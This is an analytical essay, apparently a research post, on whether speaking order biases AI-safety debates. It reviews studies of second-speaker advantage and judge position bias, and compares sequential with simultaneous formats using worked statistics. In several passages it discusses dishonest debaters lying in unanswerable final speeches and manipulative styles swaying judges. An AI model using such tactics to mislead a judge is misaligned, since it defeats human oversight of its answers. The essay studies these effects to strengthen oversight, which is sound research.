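Feature debate assumes, among other things, that debaters never lie about a feature. Language models can lie, and the opponent has no chance to expose a lie told in the final speech. The last speaker could therefore have an advantage even when the honest evidence is additive and feature debate predicts no advantage. A large order effect is still just as worrying, but its cause may be unanswered false claims rather than a question whose answer one fact can reverse.

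The model's debaters also know everything and play perfectly. If the second speaker doesn't know the decisive fact, or doesn't realize it could use it, the order effect will be small whether or not the verdicts are accurate. Two debaters that share a mistaken belief could pass the test every time. A debater that is much stronger than its opponent may win whether it speaks first or last, which also hides the effect. A fair test would use two copies of the same AI model, and experimenters would need to repeat it as models improve, since better debaters may make more use of the final speech.

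Finally, the model's judge treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. A more suspicious judge could learn from what a debater leaves out. Suppose the answer is yes only if ten features are all 1, each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the honest debater has revealed nine 1s before running out of speeches. The model's judge gives the tenth feature even odds of being 1. But the opponent knows the tenth feature and could have won at once by revealing a 0, so its silence suggests that the feature is a 1.

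A judge who ignores the fact that debaters select their evidence is not always misled. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a model of litigation in which a jury treats selected evidence as if it were random and still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides produce evidence. In feature debate, the limit on speeches can prevent the judge from reaching that decision, as it did with the ten weak arguments against X.

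Mean accuracy can hide an order effect. Kenton and colleagues generated new debates with the positions reversed and found no significant difference in mean judge accuracy between judging one order and judging both. This is weak evidence that order had no effect, because the single-order condition already randomised whether the correct answer came first. An advantage for either position would therefore have helped the correct answer about as often as it hurt it. Detecting an order effect requires comparing the same question across the two orders. Even then, comparing only the verdicts can miss the effect, because a judge whose confidence in an answer moves from 55% to 95% picks the same winner both times.

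Re-running a sequential debate in reverse changes what each debater knew, but it also changes whose argument the judge reads first. An order effect may therefore come from the judge's reading habits. Optimal play in feature debate can never favour the first speaker, so an advantage for that side, like the one *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports among human judges, must have a cause outside the model. Simultaneous debates make it possible to change the reading order without changing what either debater had seen, and Carro and colleagues did this in 2026 by swapping the arguments within each round.

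Verdicts that depend on reading order alone also tend to be unreliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) had four language models choose the better of two finished responses, with no debate, then choose again with the order swapped. When a judge's choice changed, its original verdict matched the benchmark's reference answer only 47–51% of the time, which is about chance. When the choice stayed the same, the verdict matched 60–69% of the time, so even the most accurate judge was wrong on almost a third of those pairs.

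## Do language models that speak second win more often?

In a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the second debater won significantly more than half the time in five of six pairings of language models in sequential debates. But the second debater may also have had the easier side to defend, so the experiment doesn't show how much it gained from speaking second. A year earlier, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates. The two results are compatible, because a large advantage for the second speaker can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

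### A test with moral dilemmas

Carro's team started with 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. One was whether a personal trainer whose client asks about certifications should claim more than they have. The researchers asked each model every question several times and then reworded it. They dropped any question on which a model's answers were inconsistent after rewording, which left 145.

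The debaters were o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. Each pairing of debaters argued each question twice in the sequential format, with a different model opening each time, for 290 debates per pairing. The questions have no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can measure win rates but not the judge's accuracy.

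If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of the 290 debates. The standard deviation of that count is √(290 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8.5, so the second debater would need about 163 wins, or 56%, to show an advantage in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. Carro and colleagues plot the six counts without listing them, and report that five are far above what chance would produce. The exception is o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the second debater's estimated win rate was still above one half.

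The gap in skill between o3 and Gemini may explain part of this exception. o3 won 76% of their sequential debates. Carro and colleagues convert win rates into Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess, on which the chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. A 76% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 200 points. Suppose that speaking second is worth 50 points. Between equal debaters, the second speaker then wins 57% of the time, or about 166 debates out of 290, which is significant. If one debater is 200 points stronger, it wins 81% of the time when it speaks second and 70% when it speaks first. The second speaker's overall win rate is then the average of 81% and 30%, about 55%, or 160 debates. The same bonus is no longer significant.

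The models' ratings were similar in the two formats:

| Model | Elo in sequential debates | Elo in simultaneous debates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 107.6 | 110.7 | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 12.9 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −53.8 | −88.3 | −34.5 |
| GPT-4o | −59.8 | −35.3 | +24.5 |

The format mattered most for the two weaker models, which swapped ranks. Based on their ratings, Gemini would beat GPT-4o in 51% of sequential debates and 42% of simultaneous ones.

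Each model spoke first in half of its sequential debates, so these ratings don't measure the second speaker's advantage directly. But any advantage from speaking order should bring the ratings closer together. If the second speaker always won, each model would win half its debates against each opponent, and all four would have the same rating. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings was smaller in the sequential format, at 167 points compared with 199. Anything else that favoured the second debater, such as an easier stance to defend, would also have narrowed the gap.

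### Did the second debater have the easier side?

Before each sequential debate, the researchers asked the first debater which stance it wanted to defend and described the judge to it. They chose a character for this judge that conflicted with the model's own beliefs. In the paper's example, a model that puts duty above retribution has to persuade a vindictive judge who approves of vigilante justice. The second debater had to take the remaining stance. Both debaters wrote their speeches for the judge in the description, but the researchers gave the actual judge no such character and told it to stay objective.

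Many models chose the stance that would suit the described judge over the one they believed. This probably put them at a disadvantage, since Carro and colleagues also found that models were less persuasive when they argued against their own beliefs. The actual judge also had preferences, favouring the same stance in an average of 86% of the twelve sequential debates on a question. Choosing by coin flip would give about 61%. The judge was almost as consistent in the simultaneous debates, where each model defended both stances, so speaking order alone doesn't explain the preference.

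If the judge shared the debaters' belief that a trainer shouldn't invent certifications, a first debater who switched sides to please the imaginary judge had taken the losing side. Suppose the judge picks the stance that the debaters believe 86% of the time and ignores speaking order completely. If the first debater switches in a share s of debates, the second debater's win rate is

0.86s + 0.14(1 − s).

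If s is 60%, the second debater wins 57% of the time even though order has no effect, and over 290 debates that result would be statistically significant. If s is 40%, the second debater wins only 43% of the time, which could hide a real advantage from speaking second. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether first debaters switched more or less than half the time. Carro and colleagues say that models tended to prefer the stance that suited the described judge, which makes a bias towards the second debater more likely.

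The researchers repeated each debate with the other model choosing a stance and speaking first. This prevents a difference in skill from looking like an effect of order, but it doesn't always balance the stances. With o3 and GPT-4o as the debaters and X and Y as the stances, there are two possibilities:

| What the models choose | Debate | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | 1 | o3 defends X | GPT-4o defends Y |
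| Both choose X | 2 | GPT-4o defends X | o3 defends Y |
| o3 chooses X, GPT-4o chooses Y | 1 | o3 defends X | GPT-4o defends Y |
| o3 chooses X, GPT-4o chooses Y | 2 | GPT-4o defends Y | o3 defends X |

When the models choose opposite stances, the second speaker defends each stance once, and the judge's preference between X and Y cancels out. When both choose X, the second speaker defends Y in both debates. If the judge prefers Y, the second speaker will probably win twice, and this will look like an advantage from speaking second.

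In an appendix, Carro and colleagues write that each debater argues both stances and opens at least once, so an imbalance can't come from how stances were assigned. But with only two debates per question, that happens exactly when both models choose X. Full balance would take four debates per question, with each model defending each stance once as first speaker and once as second. The debates in which the models chose opposite stances would already give a cleaner estimate of the effect of speaking order than the full set.

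Repeating a stance in this way also makes the statistical test too lenient. If the judge decided entirely on stance and the second speaker always had the same stance in both debates, only 145 of the 290 results would be independent. The second speaker would then need about 170 wins for significance instead of 163. The results Carro and colleagues describe might well be far enough from an even split to pass this stricter test, but passing it wouldn't show whether the cause was the order or the stance.

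Comparing the results with the simultaneous debates doesn't solve the problem either, because the two formats differed in more than their schedules. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued for both sides and neither chose a side. The debaters' instructions also differed slightly. Only the first debater's opening prompt told it not to add a concluding summary because more rounds would follow.

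The experiment is good evidence that the second debater won more often under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that speaking second was the reason.

### How an order effect can leave accuracy unchanged

Kenton and colleagues assigned each debater an answer instead of letting debaters choose. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets of questions with known answers, covering subjects such as reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and interpreting images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a much weaker model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

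For their main results, Kenton and colleagues ran simultaneous debates in which each debater wrote four versions of a speech and submitted the most persuasive. When they compared simultaneous with sequential debates, the debaters wrote only one version. Judge accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats, and they took this as a sign that "the potential asymmetry is unimportant".

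That is true of its effect on average accuracy, at least as far as they could tell from their data. But average accuracy doesn't measure whether the second debater won more often. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time when the debater with the correct answer speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. If each happens in half the debates, accuracy is 70%, the same as if judges were right 70% of the time in either order.

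In general, let a₁ be the judge's accuracy when the correct side speaks first, and a₂ its accuracy when the correct side speaks second. The second debater wins when it has the correct answer and the judge is right, or when it has the wrong answer and the judge is wrong. If the correct side speaks second half the time, then

judge accuracy = (a₁ + a₂)/2,

second debater's win rate = (a₂ + 1 − a₁)/2 = 1/2 + (a₂ − a₁)/2.

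Accuracy depends on the sum of a₁ and a₂, while the win rate depends on the difference between them. Very different order effects can therefore produce the same accuracy:

| Accuracy when the correct side speaks first | Accuracy when the correct side speaks second | Overall judge accuracy | Second debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
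| 40% | 100% | 70% | 80% |

The same formulas work when the first speaker has the advantage. The human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* were 63% accurate when the true side spoke first and 41% accurate when it spoke second, which gives an overall accuracy of about 52% and a win rate of about 61% for the first speaker.

Speaking last may help true and false answers by different amounts, so a real order effect could change accuracy. But the change may be very small. For example, if a judge who would otherwise be right 70% of the time favors the second speaker by 0.5 in log-odds, the judge is right about 79% of the time when the correct side speaks second and 59% when it speaks first. If the correct side speaks second in half the debates, overall accuracy falls from 70% to 69%, while the second speaker wins 60% of the debates.

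An experiment would need about 200 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate for the second speaker. Detecting a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy with the same probability would take roughly 30,000 debates in each format, if the debates were independent. Using the same questions in both formats would reduce this number, but Kenton's nine question sets contain only 1,152 questions in total. An experiment of that size could easily miss the drop in accuracy caused by a large order effect.

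The order effect may still have been small. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant change in accuracy when they cut the debates from three rounds to one, so the judges may have gained little from rebuttals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar result for debates about code and logic in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. Removing the later rebuttals did not measurably change the judge's performance, and one independent critique provided most of the benefit. If rebuttals barely affect the judge, Bob gains little from having one more than Alice. But these results also concern the judge's performance, which would not change if rebuttals helped true and false answers equally.

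The type of question may also matter. In some of Kenton's tasks, a judge can check a step in a calculation or confirm that a quotation comes from the article. Carro's judge had no comparable way to check a moral argument, so the last speech may have influenced it more. To compare the two experiments, we would need Bob's win rate in Kenton's sequential debates, counted separately for true and false answers.

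### Do AI judges favour the side that finishes?

A second debater could also win more often because the judge favours whoever speaks last. Liu, Liu and He (2024) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge debates that people had written on debate.org. The debates had three to five rounds, and the researchers took the winner from the audience's votes on which side made the more convincing arguments. They left out debates in which the vote difference was two or less.

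They then selected 1,300 debates so that the side arguing for the motion (Pro) and the side arguing against it (Con) each spoke last in half of them. Each side won half of the debates in which it spoke last and half of the others. A judge who always agreed with the audience would therefore pick the last speaker in exactly half of the debates.

With the debaters labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 816 of the 1,284 debates with a usable verdict, or 64%. GPT-4 did so in 715 of 1,299, or 55%. The researchers repeated the test with other labels because both models also preferred some labels to others. Across all label sets, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker 63–67% of the time and GPT-4 did so 53–55%. The effect was statistically significant in every case.

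These percentages measure how much more the models favoured the last speaker than the human audience did. If the audience was also biased towards the last speaker, the votes used to balance the debates include that bias, and the models' full bias could be larger than the percentages.

Carro's judge was a different model, so its bias may have been larger or smaller than GPT-4's. A bias of the same size would have given the second debater only about 154 to 160 wins in 290 debates, too few for statistical significance. It therefore would not explain the results in Carro's five significant pairings unless the stances or the extra chance to reply also contributed.

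Liu's experiment can't show why the models favoured the last speaker, because the last speech was both the final thing the model read and a speech that the opponent never answered. GPT-4's weaker preference might suggest that better judges have less of this bias, but two models from the same company are too few to establish a trend. Liu and colleagues warn that later models may behave differently.

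### Human debates

In the wider collection of debate.org debates, guessing that the last speaker won matches the audience's verdict 67.5% of the time. Part of this could be because Con spoke last in about 78% of the debates and won about 60% overall. If speaking last had no effect and Con won 60% of the time in either position, the last speaker would win 0.78 × 0.60 + 0.22 × 0.40, or about 56% of the time, which is about twelve points below the actual figure. If the percentages all describe the same set of debates, last speakers won about two thirds of the time whether they argued Pro or Con.

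But debate.org did not randomly assign who spoke first. In an example that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the first speaker thanks "whoever accepts this challenge". The person who accepts can choose a topic they know well or an opponent who looks weak, and would then be more likely to win even if speaking last gave no advantage.

Monash Debaters published an analysis of a 2014 tournament in which sixteen leading university teams debated in the British Parliamentary format. Each debate has two teams supporting the motion and two opposing it. The opening government team speaks first and the closing opposition team speaks last. Experienced judges and panels of people who had never debated competitively each ranked the teams in twenty debates. Both groups tended to rank the closing opposition higher and the opening government lower, and this tendency was stronger among the inexperienced judges.

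The organisers found the same basic pattern in results from seven years of the tournament and from the 2014 world championship, so it is unlikely that the pattern in the twenty debates was due to chance. The result from inexperienced judges suggests that it doesn't come from habits judges learn in competitive debating either. But the closing opposition always opposes the motion as well as speaking last, and opposing a motion may be easier than defending one. The points also rise and fall from one speaking position to the next instead of increasing steadily, so order can't be the whole explanation.

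### Newer models

Some studies with newer models have used simultaneous speeches, so they cannot test whether the second speaker has an advantage. Carro and colleagues used this format in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters, and Elasky and Nakasako used it with GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B.

The advantage could grow or shrink as models improve. It may grow if stronger debaters make better use of the chance to reply to everything their opponent has written, or shrink if stronger judges notice when a final speech raises a point the other side had no chance to answer. Carro's 2025 result is a poor guide to the size of the advantage today because it came from models that their developers have since replaced and used a single judge.

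## Does the order in which a judge reads the arguments matter by itself?

Reading order can matter by itself. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters have the same information when they write, but the judge still has to read one speech before the other, and a judge with presentation-order bias favours the argument it reads first or last. Some AI judges are so biased that they change their verdict when the order of the same speeches is reversed. An experiment from October 2026 suggests that people strongly favour the side they read first, but its design can't separate the effect of reading order from the effect of the stories the speeches were about.

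### Primacy and recency

Psychologists call an advantage for the first message primacy and an advantage for the last one recency. Solomon Asch demonstrated primacy in *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946) with a list of six adjectives. One group heard that a person was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and another heard the same words in reverse. The group that heard the favourable words first thought better of the person. One explanation is that the early words change how people interpret the later ones. Stubbornness in an intelligent person, for example, can look like conviction.

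In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, Miller and Campbell (1959) rearranged the transcript of a civil trial so that all the plaintiff's material formed one block and all the defendant's formed another. Participants received the blocks in either order, back to back or a week apart. They gave their opinions straight after the second block or a week later.

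The results depended on both delays. Forgetting offers an explanation, because people forget quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. Suppose a case has a strength of 10 when it is fresh, 9 once the judge has also heard the other side, 4 after a week and 3 after two weeks. Suppose also that going first adds a lasting 1. These invented numbers reproduce the pattern that Miller and Campbell found:

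| Gap between the cases | Time of judgment | Result | Strength of first case | Strength of second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | No clear order effect | 9 + 1 = 10 | 10 |
| None | A week later | Primacy | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 |
| A week | At once | Recency | 4 + 1 = 5 | 10 |
| A week | A week later | No clear order effect | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 |

People who judge AI debates usually read the whole transcript in one sitting and decide right away, as in the top row. So Miller and Campbell's result gives little reason to expect a large order effect among them, although speeches in a debate alternate instead of forming two blocks. The explanation based on forgetting doesn't apply to a language model, which has the full transcript available when it answers, so the model's biases need to be measured separately.

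### Human judges of AI debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 participants each judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Language models wrote six speeches for each debate. Both sides retold the facts, then both made an accusation, and then both gave a rebuttal. Participants picked the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

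In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers gave one side a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or extra length. The gap was wider among the 72 participants who each judged one of the other four debates. Of these, 24 of 32 (75%) were right when the true side came first, compared with 13 of 40 (32%) when it came second.

Neither side had an extra reply in the debates behind these figures. The paper describes the debaters as taking turns, which would normally give the later side more to reply to, but the models worked from fixed plans. For the accusations, the prompt told each model to make an independent argument and not to answer its opponent. For the rebuttals, each model answered the accusation in its opponent's plan without seeing the opponent's wording, so the later side could not answer the earlier side's rebuttal. This also let the researchers rewrite one side's speeches in a manipulative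 style and leave the other side's unchanged.

The debaters therefore had the same information as in a simultaneous debate, although participants read the arguments in a fixed order. The result doesn't conflict with the second-speaker advantage that Carro and colleagues reported, because their second speakers could read and answer their opponents.

The side that went first did have one advantage, because its opening speech introduced participants to the case. Each opening contained only true facts from the story, but the researchers chose ones that favoured the speaker's side. Participants might have interpreted the second side's version in light of the first, much as Asch's listeners may have done with his adjectives.

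The other possible explanation is that the true side had a stronger case in the debates where it went first. There were only four stories, and the culprit's accuser always went first in two of them and always went second in the other two. Comparing the two positions therefore also means comparing two stories with two different ones. The paper says that its design lets it estimate the effect of position "without confounding" because position is uncorrelated with which side is right, but that doesn't rule out an effect from differences between the stories.

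The paper's appendices make it possible to compare the stories in three ways:

| Story | Culprit's accuser speaks | Accuracy of human judges who explained their choice | Accuracy of six AI judges | Culprit's share of readers' guilty votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% | 51% | 84% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66% | 34% | 53% |
| Stolen trophy | Second | 51% | 71% | 86% |
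| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 56% | 58% |

The last column gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes that went to the two suspects in the debate. The votes come from a website where people read the original stories and vote on each suspect. Each pair of stories contains an easy one and a hard one, so the stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke second were not harder for people who read them in full. This supports an order effect. But participants in the experiment saw only the debates, and a story with an easy solution can still lead to a weak speech.

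The necklace story shows how much can depend on a single clue, in this case the marks the culprit's heels had left in a bedroom carpet. Of the 34 participants who based their explanation on physical evidence, 29 chose correctly, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. In the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke second, participants based their explanation on physical evidence only three times in total. They may have done worse on those stories because the debates gave them less physical evidence to use.

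The six AI judges read the same debates in the same order and showed the opposite pattern. Their combined verdicts were right 43% of the time when the true side came first and 63% when it came second. The researchers had used these models to choose which manipulated debates to keep, but the four unmanipulated debates show the same pattern, with 5 of 12 verdicts correct when the true side came first and 8 of 12 when it came second. People may favour the side they read first and these models the side they read last, or people and models may have found different cases convincing.

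The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the human result. That calculation treats the participants as 369 separate tests of speaking order, but order varied only between four stories. There are six ways to choose which two stories put the culprit's accuser first. Even if order had no effect, a random choice would give that order to the two stories with the highest accuracy one time in six, producing the largest possible gap in this direction.

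The researchers could have settled the question by swapping the order of the two sides at every stage for half of each debate's judges. The debate would still have made sense in the swapped order because the models had not replied to each other's wording.

The same uncertainty affects the study's finding about rhetoric. Participants chose the side with the manipulative style 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The average is about 58.5%, so the style added about 8.5 points to an even split. Speaking first appeared to add about another 8.5 points, and speaking second appeared to subtract the same amount. A side that spoke second therefore needed the manipulative style to be chosen half the time. The two positions involve the same four stories, with the true side first in half of them, but the apparent effect of position could still reflect how convincing the four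 opening sides happened to be.

Khan and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they randomised which answer came first for their human judges. They report minimal positional bias when people judged debates about science-fiction stories. With only 47 questions, their test could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected a gap of 20 points or more. Their judges also saw quotations that a software tool had checked against the story, so they had more to judge by than the order of the speeches.

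### How much can position sway an AI judge?

Among the AI judges that Khan and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest positional bias. GPT-4-Turbo's bias was much smaller and similar to that of the human judges. A simple model helps explain when such a bias changes the verdict.

Let e be the judge's log-odds for answer X based on the arguments alone, and let b be the bonus that the judge gives to whichever side it reads first. The judge's log-odds for X are then

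e + b when X's side comes first, and e − b when X's side comes second.

If the arguments favour either answer by more than b, that answer wins in both orders. If the margin is smaller, whichever side the judge reads first wins each time. For a judge that prefers the last speech, b is negative, and whichever side it reads last wins these close debates.

Position should therefore matter most when the judge has little other information. Khan's team found that human judges showed more positional bias when given only the question and the two answers, without arguments. Under the model, a judge with a modest bias should also be unsure whenever its verdict changes with the order. Khan's team found that confidence was lower on average in those cases.

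But in 25% of cases, GPT-4-Turbo reportedly reversed its verdict when the order changed and was still more than 98% confident. A confidence of 98% corresponds to log-odds of about 3.9. If e is the weight of the evidence for X and b is the effect of position, the judge favours X by e + b in one order and the other answer by b − e in the other. Both values are at least 3.9, so their average, b, is too. Position alone therefore counted for at least as much as evidence that is 49 times more likely if one answer is true than if the other is.

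### Judging the same debate in both orders

The usual remedy, which Khan's team used, is to swap the order of the arguments and average the judge's results from both orders. The swap reverses the order within each round but keeps the rounds in sequence, so A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3 becomes B1, A1, B2, A2, B3, A3.

Suppose e is 0.4 and b is 1. The judge gives X a probability of 80% when X's side comes first and 35% when it comes second. The average is 58%, so the judge favours X, as it would on the arguments alone. Averaging the log-odds is more accurate in this model, because b cancels and leaves exactly 0.4, or 60%.

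If the judge reports only a winner, the swap produces one vote for each answer and no decision. In an extreme case, Khan's team tried GPT-4-Base as a source of better-calibrated confidence scores and found that it always chose answer A. A swap would turn all its verdicts into ties, which would be fair to both debaters but wouldn't show who was right.

The swap in Khan's experiments exchanged the labels A and B as well as the order of the arguments. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred some labels to others, and averaging the results from before and after the swap cancels that preference too. But a changed verdict could come from either the label or the reading order, and separating the two effects would require changing one at a time.

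The swap works for simultaneous speeches because neither speech in a round refers to the other. In a sequential debate, as Carro and colleagues pointed out, the swap would put replies before the claims they answer. In the vacation debate, the judge would read Bob's answer about expedited passports before Alice's objection that raised the passport problem. Bob's answer would seem irrelevant and Alice's objection would seem unanswered, so the swap would replace the original bias with a new one.

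Kenton and colleagues found that judging both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy. The swap does make individual verdicts depend less on the order. With one random order, position bias favours each debater equally often, but it still decides some debates. If developers train debaters on those verdicts, the random order adds noise to the reward. Judging both orders removes much of that noise but requires twice as many judgments. The extra judgments are easy to get from an AI judge. A person who has already decided a debate can't come to it fresh, so a swap with human judges requires at least two people for each debate.

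Debaters also read the transcript, and the order of the arguments could affect how they respond. Khan's team gave each debater a version with its own arguments first. This treats both debaters alike, but it doesn't show whether either pays too little attention to the opponent's speeches.

### When the speakers want to agree

Researchers also use "debate" to mean several AI agents discussing a question to find the right answer together. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied groups of three agents, made up of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds and then settled the answer by majority vote. The strong agent spoke either before or after the two weak ones. The study used ten combinations of models and about 800 multiple-choice questions.

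On questions where the strong and weak agents had given different answers on their own and the group chose one of the two, the strong agent's answer won 80% of the time when it spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%. These were about 45% of all questions, so the 21-point drop means that speaking order decided whose answer won on roughly one question in ten. Many of those changes did not affect accuracy because both answers were wrong, and some improved it because the weak agents were right.

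Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias. But when the strong agent speaks last, two copies of the same model have already spoken, one after the other, and may well agree. The strong agent may give in because it is outnumbered rather than because it spoke late. Testing one strong agent with one weak agent would help separate these explanations, though the test would need a way to settle disagreements other than a majority vote.

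The agents' willingness to give way matters. When the researchers told the strong agent to be less agreeable, its influence when it spoke last rose by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy rose by 1.6. When they told it to be more agreeable, its influence fell by 11.1 points and the group's accuracy fell by 5.1.

Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that found the opposite order effect. In that study, agents wrote their views independently, and the researchers varied the order in which the agents read these views before updating their answers. Views that appeared later had more influence. The two results are compatible because an early speaker in Xu's experiment could shape what the others wrote, while in Zhang's the views were already complete and only their position changed. Zhang's setup is closer to a judge reading simultaneous speeches.

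In Xu's groups, the agents both speak and vote, so an early speech can win by changing the other speakers' minds. In a debate before a judge, each debater has a fixed answer to defend. If Alice speaks first and persuades Bob that Alaska is the better choice, Bob is still supposed to argue for Bali, and only the judge decides who wins. The first speaker's influence in a cooperative group is therefore poor evidence about which debater will win.

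The separation isn't perfect, because a language model may not stick to its assigned answer. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. They attribute this to training that rewards honesty, and don't report whether debaters were more likely to concede after reading the opponent's case. If they were, speaking first in a sequential debate could help an honest debater, because the dishonest opponent would read the honest case before replying and might concede.

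## What does simultaneous speaking fix, and what does it cost?

Simultaneous speaking removes the advantage that Bob, the second debater, has over Alice, but it does so by taking away one of his replies without giving her an extra one. Whether the judge then picks the right answer more often depends on whether the honest or the dishonest debater needed that reply more.

In the format that Khan and colleagues used, each round works like this:

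1. The software freezes the transcript at the end of the previous round.
2. It sends the frozen transcript to both debaters, with nearly identical instructions, and collects a speech from each.
3. It adds the two speeches to the transcript together.
4. The next round starts from the longer transcript. After the last round, the judge reads everything and chooses.

The debaters don't have to write at the same moment. A computer can generate Alice's speech first and Bob's second, as long as Bob's prompt leaves out what Alice has just written.

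In a three-round debate with simultaneous speaking, each side can answer two of the other's speeches. This makes the sides equal but leaves two speeches unanswered instead of one. If we count every chance to reply to any of the opponent's earlier speeches, Alice has three in either format, while Bob drops from six to three. Over n rounds, switching to simultaneous speaking removes n of Bob's chances to reply and none of Alice's.

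Simultaneous speaking also makes the exchange shallower. In a three-round sequential debate, each speech can answer the one before it, so a single line of argument can run through all six speeches. In a simultaneous debate, it advances one step per round and stops after three. In the vacation debate, if Alice and Bob speak in turn, they get from Bali to the passport problem to the expedited passport by B2, and Alice can still reply in A3. If they speak simultaneously, the same steps take B1, A2 and B3, so Alice has no chance to reply. She could save a round by raising the passport problem in A1, since she knows from the start that Bob will argue for Bali, but she can only do this with objections that don't depend on what Bob says.

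### Guessing what the other side will argue

In the earlier two-by-two example, the judge's belief in X ended at 0.3 when X's side spoke first and at 0.7 when it spoke second. If both sides speak at once, neither can adapt its argument to the other's, and each does best by being unpredictable.

Argument A leaves the belief at 0.8 against a and 0.3 against b, while B leaves it at 0.2 against a and 0.7 against b. Let p be the chance that X's side argues A. The expected belief is then

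0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p if the opponent argues a,

0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p if the opponent argues b.

X's side wants the lower of these two figures to be as high as possible. This happens at p = 0.5, where the figures are equal and the expected belief is 0.5 whatever the opponent does. The opponent can do the same calculation. If it argues a with probability q, the expected belief is 0.3 + 0.5q against A and 0.7 − 0.5q against B. Both equal 0.5 at q = 0.4. So X's side argues A and B equally often, the opponent argues a 40% of the time, and neither can gain by changing its mix.

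The value of a simultaneous debate always lies between the outcomes of the two speaking orders. X's side can still make the argument it would have made as first speaker, which guarantees a belief of at least 0.3. The opponent can do the same, which keeps the average belief at or below 0.7. The result extends to longer debates by working backwards from the last round, provided each side has the same arguments available in either format.

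An expected belief of 0.5 doesn't mean that any debate ends there:

| Arguments | Chance | Judge's final belief in X |
|---|---|---|
| A and a | 20% | 0.8 |
| A and b | 30% | 0.3 |
| B and a | 20% | 0.2 |
| B and b | 30% | 0.7 |

A judge who picks X whenever their belief in X exceeds 0.5 will pick it half the time. The verdict now depends on who guessed well instead of who spoke second. In a longer debate, a debater can make up for a bad guess in the next round, unless the bad guess came in the last round.

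Random speaking order also produces an average of 0.5 here, since 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely. But that average is always the midpoint of the two sequential outcomes, while simultaneous speaking can give any value between them. Random order is also fair only before the draw, because one side still has the advantage in any particular debate.

Simultaneous speaking also removes a way to check how reliable the debates are. Kovařík and Carey's warning sign is a result that changes when the debaters swap turns, and a simultaneous debate has no turns to swap. A question whose answer depends on the last fact revealed is still just as fragile. The designer could detect this by running a sample of the questions sequentially, in both orders.

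### When the honest side needs to hear the objection

Equal treatment can make the judge less accurate, especially when a question contains many pairs like Kovařík and Carey's example of an "unlikely problem" and an "equally unlikely fix."

Suppose a true claim has ten apparent flaws, each with its own fix. In a one-round debate, the liar names one flaw and the honest debater names one fix. The judge rejects the claim if the fix doesn't match the flaw.

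If the honest debater speaks second, it hears the flaw and names the right fix, so it always wins. If it speaks first, it has to name a fix before hearing any flaw, and the liar then picks one of the other nine flaws, so the honest debater always loses. With a random order, it wins half the time.

If the debaters speak simultaneously, the honest one has to guess which of the ten flaws the liar chose. The liar chooses at random, so the guess is right one time in ten. Both debaters have the same information about each other, but the judge's accuracy falls from 50% to 10%.

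With a second simultaneous round, the honest debater must also match the liar's new flaw, which it does one time in nine, so its chance of winning falls to one in ninety. Longer speeches help. If the honest debater can fit five fixes into one speech, its chance of winning a one-round debate rises to 50%, the same as with random order, and with more than five it does better. So how much simultaneous speaking hurts the honest debater depends on how many of the likely objections it can answer in advance.

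Simultaneous speaking loses information that even a judge who understands the game can't recover. Suppose that half of the claims are true and that the flaws in false claims have no fix. In simultaneous debates, the judge sees an unanswered flaw in 90% of the true claims and all of the false ones, so an unanswered flaw barely helps the judge tell them apart. The best policy is still to accept a claim only when the defender's fix matches the flaw, and it is right 55% of the time. With random order, the same policy is right 75% of the time, because in half of the debates the defender hears the flaw before answering, and the answer shows whether the claim is true.

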